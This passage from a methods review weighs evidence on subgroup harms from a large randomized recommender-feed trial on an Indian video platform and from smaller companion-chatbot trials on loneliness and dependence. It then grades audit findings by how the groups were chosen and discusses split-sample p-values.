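The largest experiment on the causal question tested a recommendation algorithm, not a chatbot. In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) replaced the personalized feeds of two million randomly chosen users of an Indian video platform with randomly chosen posts, and compared them with six million users who kept the algorithm. Kalra measured harm by the number of toxic posts a user saw, meaning abusive political posts of the kind that attack India's Muslim minority. The random feed reduced that number by 27% on average and time on the platform by 35%.

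Kalra preregistered the trial and grouped users by how much toxic content they had seen before it began. Among those who had seen the most, users with the algorithm saw 38 toxic posts in a month, and those with random posts saw 49% fewer, or about 19. Among those who had seen the least, users saw 10 with the algorithm and 13 with random posts. The algorithm doubled exposure in the first group and reduced it in the second. A descriptive audit would have found the gap between 38 and 10 but missed the reduction. With so many users, chance is not a serious explanation, and the pattern makes sense because random posts move everyone's feed towards the average.

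Trials of chatbots are far smaller. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) followed 981 people for four weeks and randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to different kinds of conversation. People with a stronger tendency towards emotional attachment were lonelier at the end, and those who trusted the chatbot more became more dependent on it. Both findings come from exploratory analyses of the same data, and neither was tested on a second sample.

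They are also descriptive, even though the trial was randomized. Everyone in it used a chatbot, so we can't tell whether people prone to attachment would have been just as lonely without one. The finding that the benefits of voice disappeared with heavy use has a similar weakness, because participants chose how much to use the chatbot.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), participants spent three weeks either talking to Replika, a companion chatbot, or doing a task that involved no AI. The researchers predicted in advance that lonelier people would come to see Replika as more humanlike. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarizes what appears to be the same trial, with 183 participants and word games as the other task. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, but users who saw it as more humanlike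 reported larger effects on their dealings with other people.

That last result can't identify the kind of subgroup a harm audit looks for, because users formed their view of the chatbot during the trial. The absence of an overall effect is also weak evidence about lonely users. With 183 people in two equal arms, a two-sided test has an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of about 0.41 standard deviations. For the test to have the same chance of detecting a difference between the chatbot's effects on the lonelier half and on the rest, that difference would have to be about 0.83 standard deviations, which would be very large for three weeks of conversation.

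### Grading the findings

The table sorts the main findings by how the researchers chose the groups and what data they tested them on.

| Test | Findings | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Groups found, then tested on separate data | Care-management score (Modenesi and colleagues) | Imitation patient records |
| Groups found, then tested on separate data | Chest X-rays (Bissoto and colleagues) | Some groups depend on the model's own predictions |
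| Groups found on separate data, but the analysis added later | APACHE IVa (Modenesi and colleagues) | Few hospitals |
| Groups named, result repeated by other researchers | Worse answers for non-native speakers (Poole-Dayan and colleagues, Reusens and colleagues, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens) | No sample of ordinary use |
| Groups named, one study | Names (Eloundou and colleagues), survey errors (Huang and Lee), heart patients (Adu Bonsu), toxic posts (Kalra) | Only the groups on the list |
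| Pattern explored and reported in the same data | Attachment and trust in the four-week chatbot trial | No test on other data |

A search on separate data isn't automatically better evidence than a named group. Kalra's result is more convincing than most of the gaps in the X-ray study because it comes from a very large experiment and has an obvious explanation. The grade matters most when the gap is small, there is little data and nobody predicted the pattern, as in the exploratory findings about chatbots.

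### Has anyone used the median p-value for this?

A search found no audits of model harms that combined repeated random splits with a median p-value. It did find papers on statistical methods, such as Fava's, and audits that used a single split. Fava's study of poverty in Accra is the closest in form, but it does not audit a model's errors.

The largest gap in the X-ray study is about 17 standard errors wide and would be significant in practically any split, so repeated splits would have made little difference there. They would have been more useful for APACHE IVa, by showing how often the result depends on which hospitals are chosen for the audit. The interval for its error among ventilated patients runs from 0.03 to 8.5 percentage points, so a different random choice of the 44 audit hospitals could easily have changed whether that error was significant.

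However, Modenesi and colleagues had a good reason to split the data only once, because their comparisons between models and between Black and White patients need one fixed set of groups. They suggest a more modest extension, swapping the discovery and audit samples and running the audit again.
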